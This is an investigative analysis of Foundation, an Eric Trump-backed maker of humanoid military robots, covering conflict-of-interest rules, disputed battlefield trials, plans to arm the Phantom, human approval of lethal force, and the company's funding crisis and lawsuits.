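Neither proposal would have affected Foundation's $24 million. The Army, Navy and Air Force were paying for research, not buying part of the company, so the code for investment staff would not have covered the officials who signed the contracts, and the ban would not have applied. The ban would have stopped the $620 million loan to Vulcan only if the deal also gave the office a stake.

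The ban would matter more for Unusual Machines, a drone company in which Donald Trump Jr. holds shares. In May, the company was reportedly discussing loans and equity investments with the administration, and its stock rose 50 percent on the news. The ban could also matter for Foundation if the company, which has been short of cash, asked the Office of Strategic Capital to buy its shares. The ban's effect would then depend on whether the final wording counted adult children as family, which section 208 does not do.

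A rule aimed at contracts like Foundation's would have to cover ordinary purchasing and research. Congress could require companies to disclose any stake or paid role held by a president's close relatives, and require the Pentagon to publish its reasons whenever it gave such a company work without competition. Eric Trump could still invest, but it would be harder for an official to favour Foundation unnoticed. The rule would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

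## Whether humanoid robots would give the United States a military advantage over China

Even if Congress passed such a rule, the Pentagon would still have to decide whether humanoid robots are worth buying. In arguing for a race, Eric Trump assumes that China is building humanoids its army could use and that such robots will matter in a land war. The evidence for the first assumption is mostly demonstrations. The second depends on whether a land war involves jobs that need both legs and hands, and hands are one of the Phantom MK-1's weakest points.

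### Chinese humanoids and the Chinese army

China has leading humanoid companies and has openly funded military robotics, but The Next Web reported in May that the extent of its trials was unclear. The most concrete example is a humanoid for military tasks that China demonstrated to cadets in Nanjing. The demonstration suggests that the Chinese armed forces are interested in such robots, but not that any unit owns them or has trained with them. France 24 has exposed some videos of a Chinese "robot army" as fakes.

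Dean Fankhauser, whose firm Robozaps runs a marketplace for commercial humanoids, told the BBC in June that it was "fanciful" to think China would arm its humanoids and fight effectively with them if a war over Taiwan began today. In the article, republished by Hiru News as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, he said this was because the impressive Chinese displays had taken place in highly controlled settings. He added that things might be different in five or ten years. Fankhauser's business gains from enthusiasm about humanoids, which makes his scepticism more credible.

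China's civilian production could still help its army later, because a factory that makes motors, gears and batteries for warehouse robots could make them for military ones. But a robot built to move boxes across a flat floor needs weatherproofing, a longer-lasting battery and different training before it is useful to a soldier. The number of humanoids China ships is therefore a better guide to how large a robot force it could one day build than to what its army can do now.

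The United States is at a similar stage. A Pentagon spokesman told TIME that the department "continues to explore" militarised humanoid prototypes that would work alongside troops, according to the reprint in The Independent (Uganda). Fankhauser also pointed to a current US Army contest for humanoids that could eventually support soldiers in many tasks. The contest and Foundation's contracts give China about as much reason to fear an American robot army as Americans have to fear a Chinese one.

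### The trial in Ukraine

Foundation ran the only field test that either side of the argument can cite. In February 2026, it sent two MK-1 robots to an undisclosed location in Ukraine for what *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* called a "closed pilot demonstration". Pathak recalled hearing bombs go off. The demonstration may have been the first time anyone evaluated a humanoid robot at the front, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*.

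Accounts of what the robots did there have varied. TIME reported in March that Foundation had initially sent them to support reconnaissance at the front. In May, The Next Web described tests of logistics in hazardous areas, and Pathak said the tests had proved that the robots could pick up supplies in places where soldiers now risk their lives. By July, the reported tasks also included mapping the inside of buildings, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, which summarized Pathak's interview with Euronews.

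The accounts conflict most over weapons. Pathak told the BBC in June that arming the robots was part of the testing in Ukraine, but a month later he told Euronews that he expected to start testing weapons "as early as next year". In June he may have meant that the Ukrainian programme would eventually include weapons. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), a Ukrainian report from late November, described the trial as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. None of these reports describes a Phantom firing a weapon in Ukraine.

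Pathak is also the main source for the results. He said that the US government had supported the tests and that Foundation had carried them out with Ukrainian officials. The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment and the Pentagon did not answer journalists' questions. Neither government has confirmed that the robots did what he described. Foundation has not said how many supply runs they completed, over what distance, or how often a person had to steer them. Pathak's statement would be true even if two robots had made only one successful pickup each, in good weather.

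The MK-1's faults are better established, because Foundation had little reason to invent them. *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, from the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, listed low payload, short battery life and lack of waterproofing, but it was based on CNBC's reporting, so it isn't a second assessment of the trial. Pathak told Euronews the payload was 25 to 30 kilograms, somewhat more than the figure usually given.

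The MK-1 that the BBC's reporter saw in San Francisco also had no battery, could not get up after a fall, and had weak, clumsy hands without proper wrists. TIME's reporter had watched Phantoms fall more than once. For a supply robot, falling over may be the worst of these faults. If an 80-kilogram machine falls on an exposed road and cannot get up, the army has to abandon it and its load or send soldiers to fetch them, which exposes the soldiers to the risk the robot was supposed to remove.

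Foundation says it designed the MK-2 around these lessons. It can recover from a fall, and Pathak told Euronews that it would withstand impacts of nearly 100 times the force of gravity, up from 12 to 15 times. InternetUA said that Foundation had partly fixed the earlier faults. Pathak has promised about six hours of running time from a three-kilowatt-hour battery. That allows an average of 500 watts for the motors, cameras and computers together, so a robot that spent much of its time climbing stairs with a heavy load might run for less. Robert Griffin works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which spun out Boardwalk Robotics. He told the BBC that six hours would be "very impressive", since running time was a problem for every humanoid company.

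### Wheels, tracks and four legs

Armies already have other robots for carrying supplies. Ukrainian ground robots completed a record 66,000 combat missions in the first half of 2026, or about 365 a day, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). The Next Web reported in April that ARX Robotics, which makes such vehicles, was increasing production to 1,800 a year at a new British plant.

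Simplicity is a large part of wheeled robots' appeal. A wheeled robot that loses power stays upright, while a humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance. The MK-1 uses about 20 motors to move, and TIME noted that a minor glitch in any one could disable the robot. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that making robots look like people was complex and expensive, whereas Ukraine had shown the need to "adapt rapidly and manufacture quickly and cheaply". In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) also expected cost and technical limits to favour simpler wheeled machines, despite Ukraine's interest in humanoids for combat.

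Four-legged robots are closer in price to the Phantom. The Kansas City Defender, an activist news site, reported that a Vision 60, a robot dog made by the American company Ghost Robotics, costs $130,000. That is slightly less than the $150,000 usually quoted for a Phantom and less than half the $300,000 that Pathak said the US government pays for one. The government price is uncertain, however, because Politis reported that military customers paid about $100,000 per Phantom.

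The best argument for a human shape is that it could give robots an advantage over tracked robots and robot dogs when fighting inside buildings. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, pointed out that stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors "were created for human movement".

*Eric Trump's Humanoid Robots To Be Used In Gaza Genocide* (Johnstone, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a Financial Times report about a possible sale to Israel. According to the report, LeBlanc said in November that Foundation was discussing supplying Israel with up to 1,000 Phantoms to patrol Hamas tunnels under Gaza and possibly fight there. He had toured tunnels with an MK-1 in September. This suggests that a foreign army was willing to look at the robot, but LeBlanc described the talks as preliminary and the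 visit as a tour.

The case for humanoids over robot dogs depends on their hands, which are at roughly human height and could open a door, climb a ladder or pick up a rifle. Robot dogs also have legs. The Vision 60 can scout underground and climb over debris, and Fankhauser said that four-legged robots cross terrain faster and more efficiently. Foundation's robot therefore has to be good with its hands to justify its shape, and in June the MK-1 was not. Griffin considered it an open question whether the company could build hands that could use a weapon made for a person.

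Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales' AI institute thinks armies will replace soldiers with tracked, flying and underwater machines before humanoids. His prediction seems especially apt for a war with China. If China blockaded Taiwan, as in TIME's example, the first confrontations would be at sea, where the ability to climb stairs would be of little help. Humanoids would become relevant if troops later fought for Taiwan's cities, but they would give an advantage only if they could do something that a soldier with a robot dog and a few small drones could not.

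### How well AI can control a humanoid

A robot fighting indoors would have to deal with rooms it had never seen. The Phantom's control system, Cortex, uses one AI model to plan a task. A second, the "world model", predicts how the surroundings will respond to each movement, so that the robot can act without falling or breaking things. Foundation trained the world model on internet videos and on data from the robot's own activity, including playing with children's blocks. According to InternetUA, the company says the new version, Cortex II, may need only 60 demonstrations to learn a task.

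The field is moving quickly, and Fankhauser's remark in June that commercial humanoids could barely handle warehouse packing already looks out of date. Five months later, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

General-purpose language models can also control a humanoid, at least in simulation. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated robot. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

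A 96 percent success rate is good for a production line, where a worker can correct the occasional mistake, but it would be less impressive on a supply run. If a run required ten actions in a row, each with a 96 percent chance of success, and any failure ended it, the robot would complete about two runs in three. At 61 percent per action, it would complete fewer than one in a hundred. Actual results would be better than this because a robot can often try again, but one that has dropped a crate under fire may not get the chance.

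A factory also has level floors, steady lighting and parts that arrive in set positions. A simulation includes mud or worn joints only if a programmer adds them. Griffin's example of a hard military task was jumping through a window of unknown height, landing on uneven ground and immediately finding a way through an unfamiliar interior. He said people assume humanoids have human abilities because they look human, but such systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet".

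Opponents in combat would also try to fool the robot, unlike workers on a Mercedes-Benz production line. Griffin said that soldiers had easily fooled AI systems by turning somersaults or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. Training on more examples of such tricks would help, but opponents can invent new ones, and they would learn from each robot they defeated.

Colby Adcock, chief executive of the military AI company Scout AI, told TIME in March that humanoids were "probably a couple years out" from combat. He sits on the board of Figure AI, his brother's humanoid company, so he has an interest in optimistic forecasts. LeBlanc went further and said that humanoid soldiers would take part in America's next conflict. Machine guns took about half a century to become formidable, from Abraham Lincoln's purchase of early rapid-fire guns in 1861 to the First World War. AI is developing much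 faster than guns did, so that timeline is a poor guide to humanoids. But better software will not strengthen a robot's wrists or enlarge its battery, and Foundation has yet to show that the MK-2's improvements hold up in the field.

### Plans to arm the Phantom

Foundation has wanted to arm its robots since at least December 2025, when Pathak told Assembly Magazine that pretending robots need no weapons "sounds virtuous" but is not. Some other makers of legged robots have publicly opposed arming them because of the risk of harm, but Pathak considers it dangerous that more companies do not follow Foundation's example. The tests he has arranged with the US military involve handling weapons without firing them.

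Pathak's plans for the next step have slipped or changed. *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem* (Dellinger, 2026), citing WIRED, reported that he said in July that Foundation would unveil something related to lethal force "in the next couple of months". Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) gave 2027 as the earliest date for the robots to become weapons. In late November, InternetUA reported that the company's defence work was focused on logistics and that it might build armed versions if the US military asked. Less than two weeks earlier, LeBlanc had described the MK-2 as ready for machine guns, so the two founders were giving different impressions of how close the robot was to combat.

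Pathak argues that armed humanoids would make war more precise. He told Euronews that a bomb is a cheaper way to destroy things, so an army would send humanoids when it wanted to spare a building and the civilians in it. A robot could, for example, enter an apartment block and capture one person. It can also wait before shooting, because its survival matters less than a soldier's.

A robot's bullets are more precise than a bomb only if it aims them at the right person. TIME gave the example of a child running towards a soldier while holding open scissors. A person would see at once that the child is no serious threat, but a robot might detect only a fast-moving figure with a blade. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, finds the human form "extra worrying" because people who get used to friendly humanoids in civilian life may fail to recognise that an armed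 one is dangerous.

An armed Phantom would also be valuable to an enemy who captured or hijacked it. Militarnyi warned that captured robots could give away sensitive data and that an opponent could jam or fake their signals. A hijacked armed robot could shoot the soldiers beside it, a greater danger than losing the ammunition and food on a supply robot.

### Who approves lethal force

Foundation has weakened its promise that a person will decide when to shoot. In November 2025, Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* reported that, according to the company, the robots would not be autonomous and human operators would make the final decision to fire. By May, Pathak was making an exception for urgent situations, and in June he told the BBC that human authorisation was less critical in some other scenarios too. InternetUA's November report again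 said that a human would make the final decision, and it mentioned no exceptions.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on automated weapons, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. TIME described the Pentagon's rules as stricter, reporting that they allow automated systems to attack only after a person approves.

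A Phantom with a human in the loop would identify an armed man in a stairwell and wait for an operator to authorise the shot, while one with a human on the loop would shoot unless a supervisor stopped it in time. A commander who was sure a building held only enemy troops could also send the robot in for ten minutes with permission to fire, with nobody watching each decision. The Pentagon could conclude that this commander had exercised appropriate judgment beforehand. Under the directive, senior officials normally have to review such a weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it.

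Pathak's exceptions would therefore not automatically break the Pentagon's rules, though they would probably bring the Phantom under that review. The directive does not require human approval for every shot, so Foundation could drop such a policy without any change in the rules. There is also still no international treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for negotiations on these weapons and five voted against. The Next Web named the United States and Russia among the countries that had blocked a treaty.

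Battlefield conditions are likely to create pressure to drop human approval. Some Ukrainian drones already select and attack targets alone because Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. A Phantom would have the same problem in a basement, one of the places where Bondar thinks humanoids could be most useful, and thick walls would make it worse. An enemy with a jammer can stop a robot that needs permission to attack, but removing that requirement would make safety depend on software that, in Griffin's experience, a man under a cardboard box could fool. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities called automation "a slippery slope" because taking people out of the decision is so appealing, and each side in a war would have trouble knowing how far the other had gone.

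## Whether the company can deliver

Rules about when a Phantom may shoot will matter little if Foundation cannot build the robots. The company has promised tens of thousands by the end of 2027. By early December 2026, it had missed payroll several times, only one of its three founders remained, and he was seeking emergency funding.

### Production targets

In 2025 Foundation aimed to make 10,000 robots the following year, according to OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers*, which summarised a NewsNation report. In April 2026 The Next Web gave a fuller plan of 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. The 2026 target was 250 times the 2025 figure. It was also between a tenth and a fifth of the 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids that all manufacturers together would ship in 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs forecast cited in the same article.

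The plan has since shrunk. In November, *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026) reported that production of the Phantom MK-2 would start in California in early 2027, with a few hundred robots at first.

| Reported | Source | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OODA Loop | 10,000 robots in 2026 |
| April 2026 | The Next Web | 40 in 2025, 10,000 in 2026, 50,000 by the end of 2027 |
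| June 2026 | Hiru News, republishing the BBC | At least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027 |
| July 2026 | Jain | A factory for 5,000 a year, opening in October; work on another for 50,000 a year to start in early 2027 |
| November 2026 | Antipov | A few hundred from early 2027, rising to several thousand by the end of that year |
| December 2026 | Focal News | 5,000 in 2027 |

A factory that can make 5,000 robots a year would make only 1,250 in its first three months, even at full speed from the first day. So by July, Pathak had given up on making 10,000 robots in 2026, whether or not he said so. There is no report that the factory opened in October, when Foundation first failed to pay its staff.

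Foundation has not published a count of the robots it has built. The "base of 40" reported by The Next Web was the target for 2025, not a confirmed result. Court papers give a better idea of the scale. In 2025 Foundation ordered $2.2 million in components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, as part of a plan for 100 robots, Focal News reported. Baro sued in August 2026, saying Foundation still owed it $1.25 million. If the order covered all 100 robots, Baro's parts alone cost about $22,000 per robot, more than the $20,000 Pathak hopes a whole robot will eventually cost.

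The Next Web expected the MK-2 in April, but it appeared in November. Delays of that length are common with new hardware. Antipov noted that Foundation had released footage of its own load, water and dust tests, but that no independent test had confirmed that the robot could carry its maximum load in bad weather.

### Prices and funding

The $24 million in research contracts would buy 80 robots at the government price of $300,000 each, less than 1 percent of the original target of 10,000 for 2026. Selling all 10,000 at that price would have required $3 billion in orders, and no purchase order from the Pentagon is known.

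The company had little money for expansion. *Foundation*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts its total funding at roughly $21 million, the later part of it raised in early 2025. The Pitchbook database, which Reuters cited, lists only the $11 million from 2024. Eric Trump invested about a year after the 2025 round, so the $21 million probably excludes his investment.

If a robot costs $150,000 to build, $21 million would pay for 140, with nothing left for wages or research. Pathak says that parts and materials for the MK-2 cost half as much as for its predecessor. But leasing makes the shortage of cash worse in the short run, because Foundation has to pay for a robot before a factory can use it. At $100,000 a year, it would take 18 months of rent to recover $150,000, even without repairs, so the company would need more money from investors if it grew faster.

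The partnership with AMD does not solve this problem. In July, Foundation said the two companies would develop robots together, using AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processors in the MK-2, Jain reported. They did not disclose the deal's value. The partnership gives Foundation a well-known supplier of the chips its software runs on, but the announcement did not commit AMD to invest or to buy robots.

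### Disputed tests and contracts

Foundation's demonstrations have also fallen short of its publicity. During a journalist's visit in July, an MK-1 tried for 15 minutes to load mortar shells and failed, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, said the technology was "a decade or even more" behind the market's expectations. His estimate may be too pessimistic, given how quickly AI control of robots improved during 2026. Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a laundry-robot company, watched a video of the demonstration and objected that an automatic turret could do the job without a humanoid.

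The same article casts doubt on the trial in Ukraine, the company's main evidence that its robots can work near a front line. Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team in February, said they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, said no demonstrations had taken place. LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo." Pathak has described hearing bombs during the tests, so he may have meant a later visit. The BBC also reported in June that the Ukrainian military was testing two units. But Foundation has not reconciled these accounts, and its claims about the trial need outside confirmation.

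The company's figures for military income are just as hard to reconcile. In *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels*, Even Chen (2026) reports LeBlanc's claim that Foundation and a firm it had bought had received more than $70 million from the US military. Focal News searched federal spending records for the $24 million contract and found no such award to Foundation. It found four contracts held by Boardwalk, worth $3.22 million in total, enough to buy ten robots at the government price.

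NBC Bay Area had earlier found at least $18 million in federal data, so one of the two searches may have included contract ceilings or work that Boardwalk shared with others. Boardwalk's research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, had won its own contract a year earlier, apparently for about $24 million. Foundation may have counted that contract as its own. If so, the money that Eric Trump boasted about on television, and that his critics complained about, went mostly to the institute.

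### Synapse and General Motors

Anyone considering advising or buying from Foundation could have read public reports about its chief executive's earlier company, Synapse, which linked financial apps to banks. When Synapse went bankrupt in 2024, the parties' records of customer balances did not match, and the banks could not tell how much each customer was owed. More than 100,000 Americans lost access to $265 million in deposits. In June 2024 the bankruptcy trustee reported that the banks held $85 million less than customers were owed, according to NECN, and the estimate later rose to as much as $96 million.

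Pathak blames one of the banks, Evolve Bank & Trust, and Evolve blames Synapse. Economy Media reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued Synapse, and that the suit led to a $55 million relief fund for customers. A federal grand jury looked into possible crimes at Synapse, but prosecutors have not charged Pathak.

He announced Foundation's first $11 million while those customers were still waiting. Todd Baker, a banking scholar at Columbia University, told American Banker that the AI frenzy had "addled the judgment" of Foundation's investors. Although a failed company does not disqualify its founder from starting another, and building robots is a different business, Synapse failed at keeping track of money, and Foundation's investors and staff now accuse him of handling money badly too.

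Foundation's early fundraising is a more direct reason for doubt. In its 2024 pitch, which went to an email group of about 1,500 executives and investors, the company said that General Motors had committed to investing and would be its first customer, with a targeted order of $300 million. It also said that a Foundation team was in a GM factory in Mexico that week, collecting data to train the robots. GM said that it had met the founders a few times but had never had "an agreement of any kind" with the company, and called any claims to the contrary "fabricated".

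LeBlanc confirmed GM's account to CNBC and said he was embarrassed that the material existed. Pathak did not respond. Whether a team is in a factory is a matter of fact, unlike the hopes that hardware start-ups often describe as plans. The episode is the best reason to be suspicious of Foundation's later numbers. CNBC had published all of it more than 18 months before Eric Trump invested.

### Missed paydays and a house in Sausalito

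The company's present troubles started with a loan. In August 2025 Pathak, then the only director, authorised Foundation to lend him $4.6 million for a house, according to court documents described by Focal News. Economy Media's summary of CNBC's reporting dated the loan to 2024, but Pathak told staff it was agreed in August 2025. In October 2025 a company whose sole principal was Pathak bought a $4.6 million property in Sausalito, near San Francisco.

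The loan equaled about a fifth of all the money Foundation is thought to have raised by then. US law bans most such loans at companies listed on a stock exchange, but Foundation is private.

A year later the company was running out of cash. In August 2026 it could not cover its payroll, and employees waited about two days until an existing investor provided a bridge loan. They were paid normally on 15 October but received nothing on 30 October.

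Pathak told staff in an email on 8 November that this was "a timing issue, not an existential one". On the evening of Friday 20 November, staff learned from a memo that their health cover had ended, retroactive to October (Faisal, 2026, *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits*). Ending insurance retroactively can leave people with bills for treatment they thought it covered. Foundation offered them temporary cover for November and promised to refund the premiums. It blamed Rippling, which ran its payroll and benefits. Rippling responded by referring to clients that cannot meet their payroll and benefits obligations.

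LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the loan to ease the shortage, and asked the company's lawyer for the paperwork. Pathak fired him on 25 November. The dismissal letter accused LeBlanc of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but named no specific incident, according to Business Insider's reading of the complaint, which Faisal summarised. LeBlanc denies the accusation. On 30 November Foundation also fired the four employees in Los Angeles who reported to him, and Pathak said the company was moving their work to San Francisco. Sethi, the third founder, has left too.

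LeBlanc sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles on Wednesday 2 December, according to Focal News, which cited court records. (Violante's date of 3 December is the day CNBC reported the case.) In the complaint, LeBlanc alleges wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, unpaid wages and defamation, and calls Pathak a "serial fraudster". He also claims that Foundation owes suppliers and other creditors about $7 million and that Pathak hid the loan from investors, though other outlets have reported that existing investors knew about it. No court has ruled on these claims, and LeBlanc has a financial interest in winning, since his dismissal, he says, puts his shares at risk.

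Pathak says that the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation", that he has put his own money into Foundation, and that he takes only a nominal salary. He is right that he borrowed the money more than a year before the first missed payday, so the loan cannot have been the immediate cause. But he also called it a short-term loan. Had he repaid it by October 2026, the $4.6 million would have covered about two-thirds of what LeBlanc says the company owes its creditors.

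In December 2025 Foundation fired its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, six weeks before his first stock options were due to vest. He has asked a court to send his claim for $100,000 in severance and expenses to arbitration. Whatever the merits of his claim, Foundation lost a senior engineer at a bad time, while it was developing the MK-2.

By early December Foundation had paid one month of back wages and then missed the November payroll for most workers. The new directors it announced on 7 December address one complaint from prospective investors, who disliked the one-man board, but appointing them does not by itself bring in the money.

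### The possible rescue by Base Group

Pathak's main hope is a $150 million investment from Base Group, about seven times what Foundation is thought to have raised before. In emails to staff, he described a long-term partnership, including a joint venture that would supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. Base confirmed to Reuters only that it was considering an investment.

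That money could pay the wages and start production, but it would come from a company that has other business with the president's family. A Base subsidiary has had an agreement to import wine from the Trump Winery since 2017. Base hosted Eric Trump at a summit in Seoul in February 2026, and in August the Trump Organization announced a golf course in South Korea with Base as its partner. Democratic senators have asked whether the $2 million payment to the Trump Organization in 2025 was connected to Base's efforts to get relief from US aluminium tariffs. Base did not address the senators' questions in its statement to Reuters.

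Base could have an innocent reason to invest, since it has factories and South Korea is short of workers. But a rescue would also protect Eric Trump's stake while Base wants something from his father's administration. If the deal goes through, the price will help show why Base invested. A valuation near the $3 billion Foundation has been asking for would be surprising for a company that cannot pay its staff.

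### The talks with Israel

Foundation has also been trying to sell Israel up to 1,000 robots for the tunnels under Gaza. LeBlanc told the Financial Times in November that he had met senior Israeli officers about the sale, and that the robots would find tripwires and disarm booby traps. According to Even Chen, he also claimed that the company was talking directly to the Israeli military's chief of staff.

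LeBlanc described the talks with Israel as preliminary, and there is no public contract, price or delivery date. The Israeli military referred questions to the defence ministry, which declined to comment. The Telegraph went further than LeBlanc, writing that Israel was expected to buy the robots. The headline *Eric Trump’s Company Moves to Send 1,000 Humanoid Combat Robots to Gaza* (Wilkins, 2026) also makes the deal sound closer than it is, although the article draws on a WIRED report that treats the talks as serious. In that report, Shannon French, a former US military ethicist, called sending autonomous armed humanoids into a war zone "outrageous, unethical and ill-advised".

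An order for 1,000 robots would be worth $150 million at the lower published price and $300 million at the price the US government pays. It would also exceed the first production run of the MK-2. Foundation fired LeBlanc, the executive who had met the officers, two weeks after the interview.

A sale would create a second conflict of interest because the Trump administration would have to approve it. Under the Arms Export Control Act, an American company needs a State Department licence to export military equipment. Unarmed robots might instead come under the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials at both departments work for the president, and they would be deciding whether his son's company could accept an order several times larger than its reported Pentagon contracts. Refusing could be as awkward for them as cancelling a contract would be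 for a Pentagon official.

The administration has to notify Congress before licensing a sale of military equipment to Israel worth $100 million or more, and 1,000 robots would cost more than that at either published price. Congress can block a sale only by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

A foreign government that depends on American weapons might order from Foundation to please the president, even if better robots were available. There is no evidence that Israel thinks this way, and the company denies that Eric Trump's political connections helped the possible deal, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Uppgifter*. If Israel paid with American military aid, US taxpayers would be funding the purchase.

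### Eric Trump during the crisis

In April Eric Trump said on television that Pathak was "doing a phenomenal job". He has not commented publicly on the missed wages, the loan or the lawsuit. He did not respond to CNBC's questions in November, and neither his spokespeople nor the Trump Organization's responded to Reuters. The closest he has come to a response is his spokesperson's statement to the Financial Times that he has no part in running Foundation.

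Eric Trump still appears to be the company's chief strategy adviser and a shareholder. Wilkins described him as both on 8 December, and there is no report that he has resigned or sold his stake.

Eric Trump may not have known about the loan when he invested, since it was not public and LeBlanc says Pathak concealed it. Synapse and the General Motors claims were public record, so any adviser who looked up the chief executive would have found them. Since then, the company has faced a choice between a bridge loan, a Korean investor and an Israeli order, a major strategic decision for a company this size. Neither Pathak nor Eric Trump, the chief strategy advisor, has said whether Trump advised on it.
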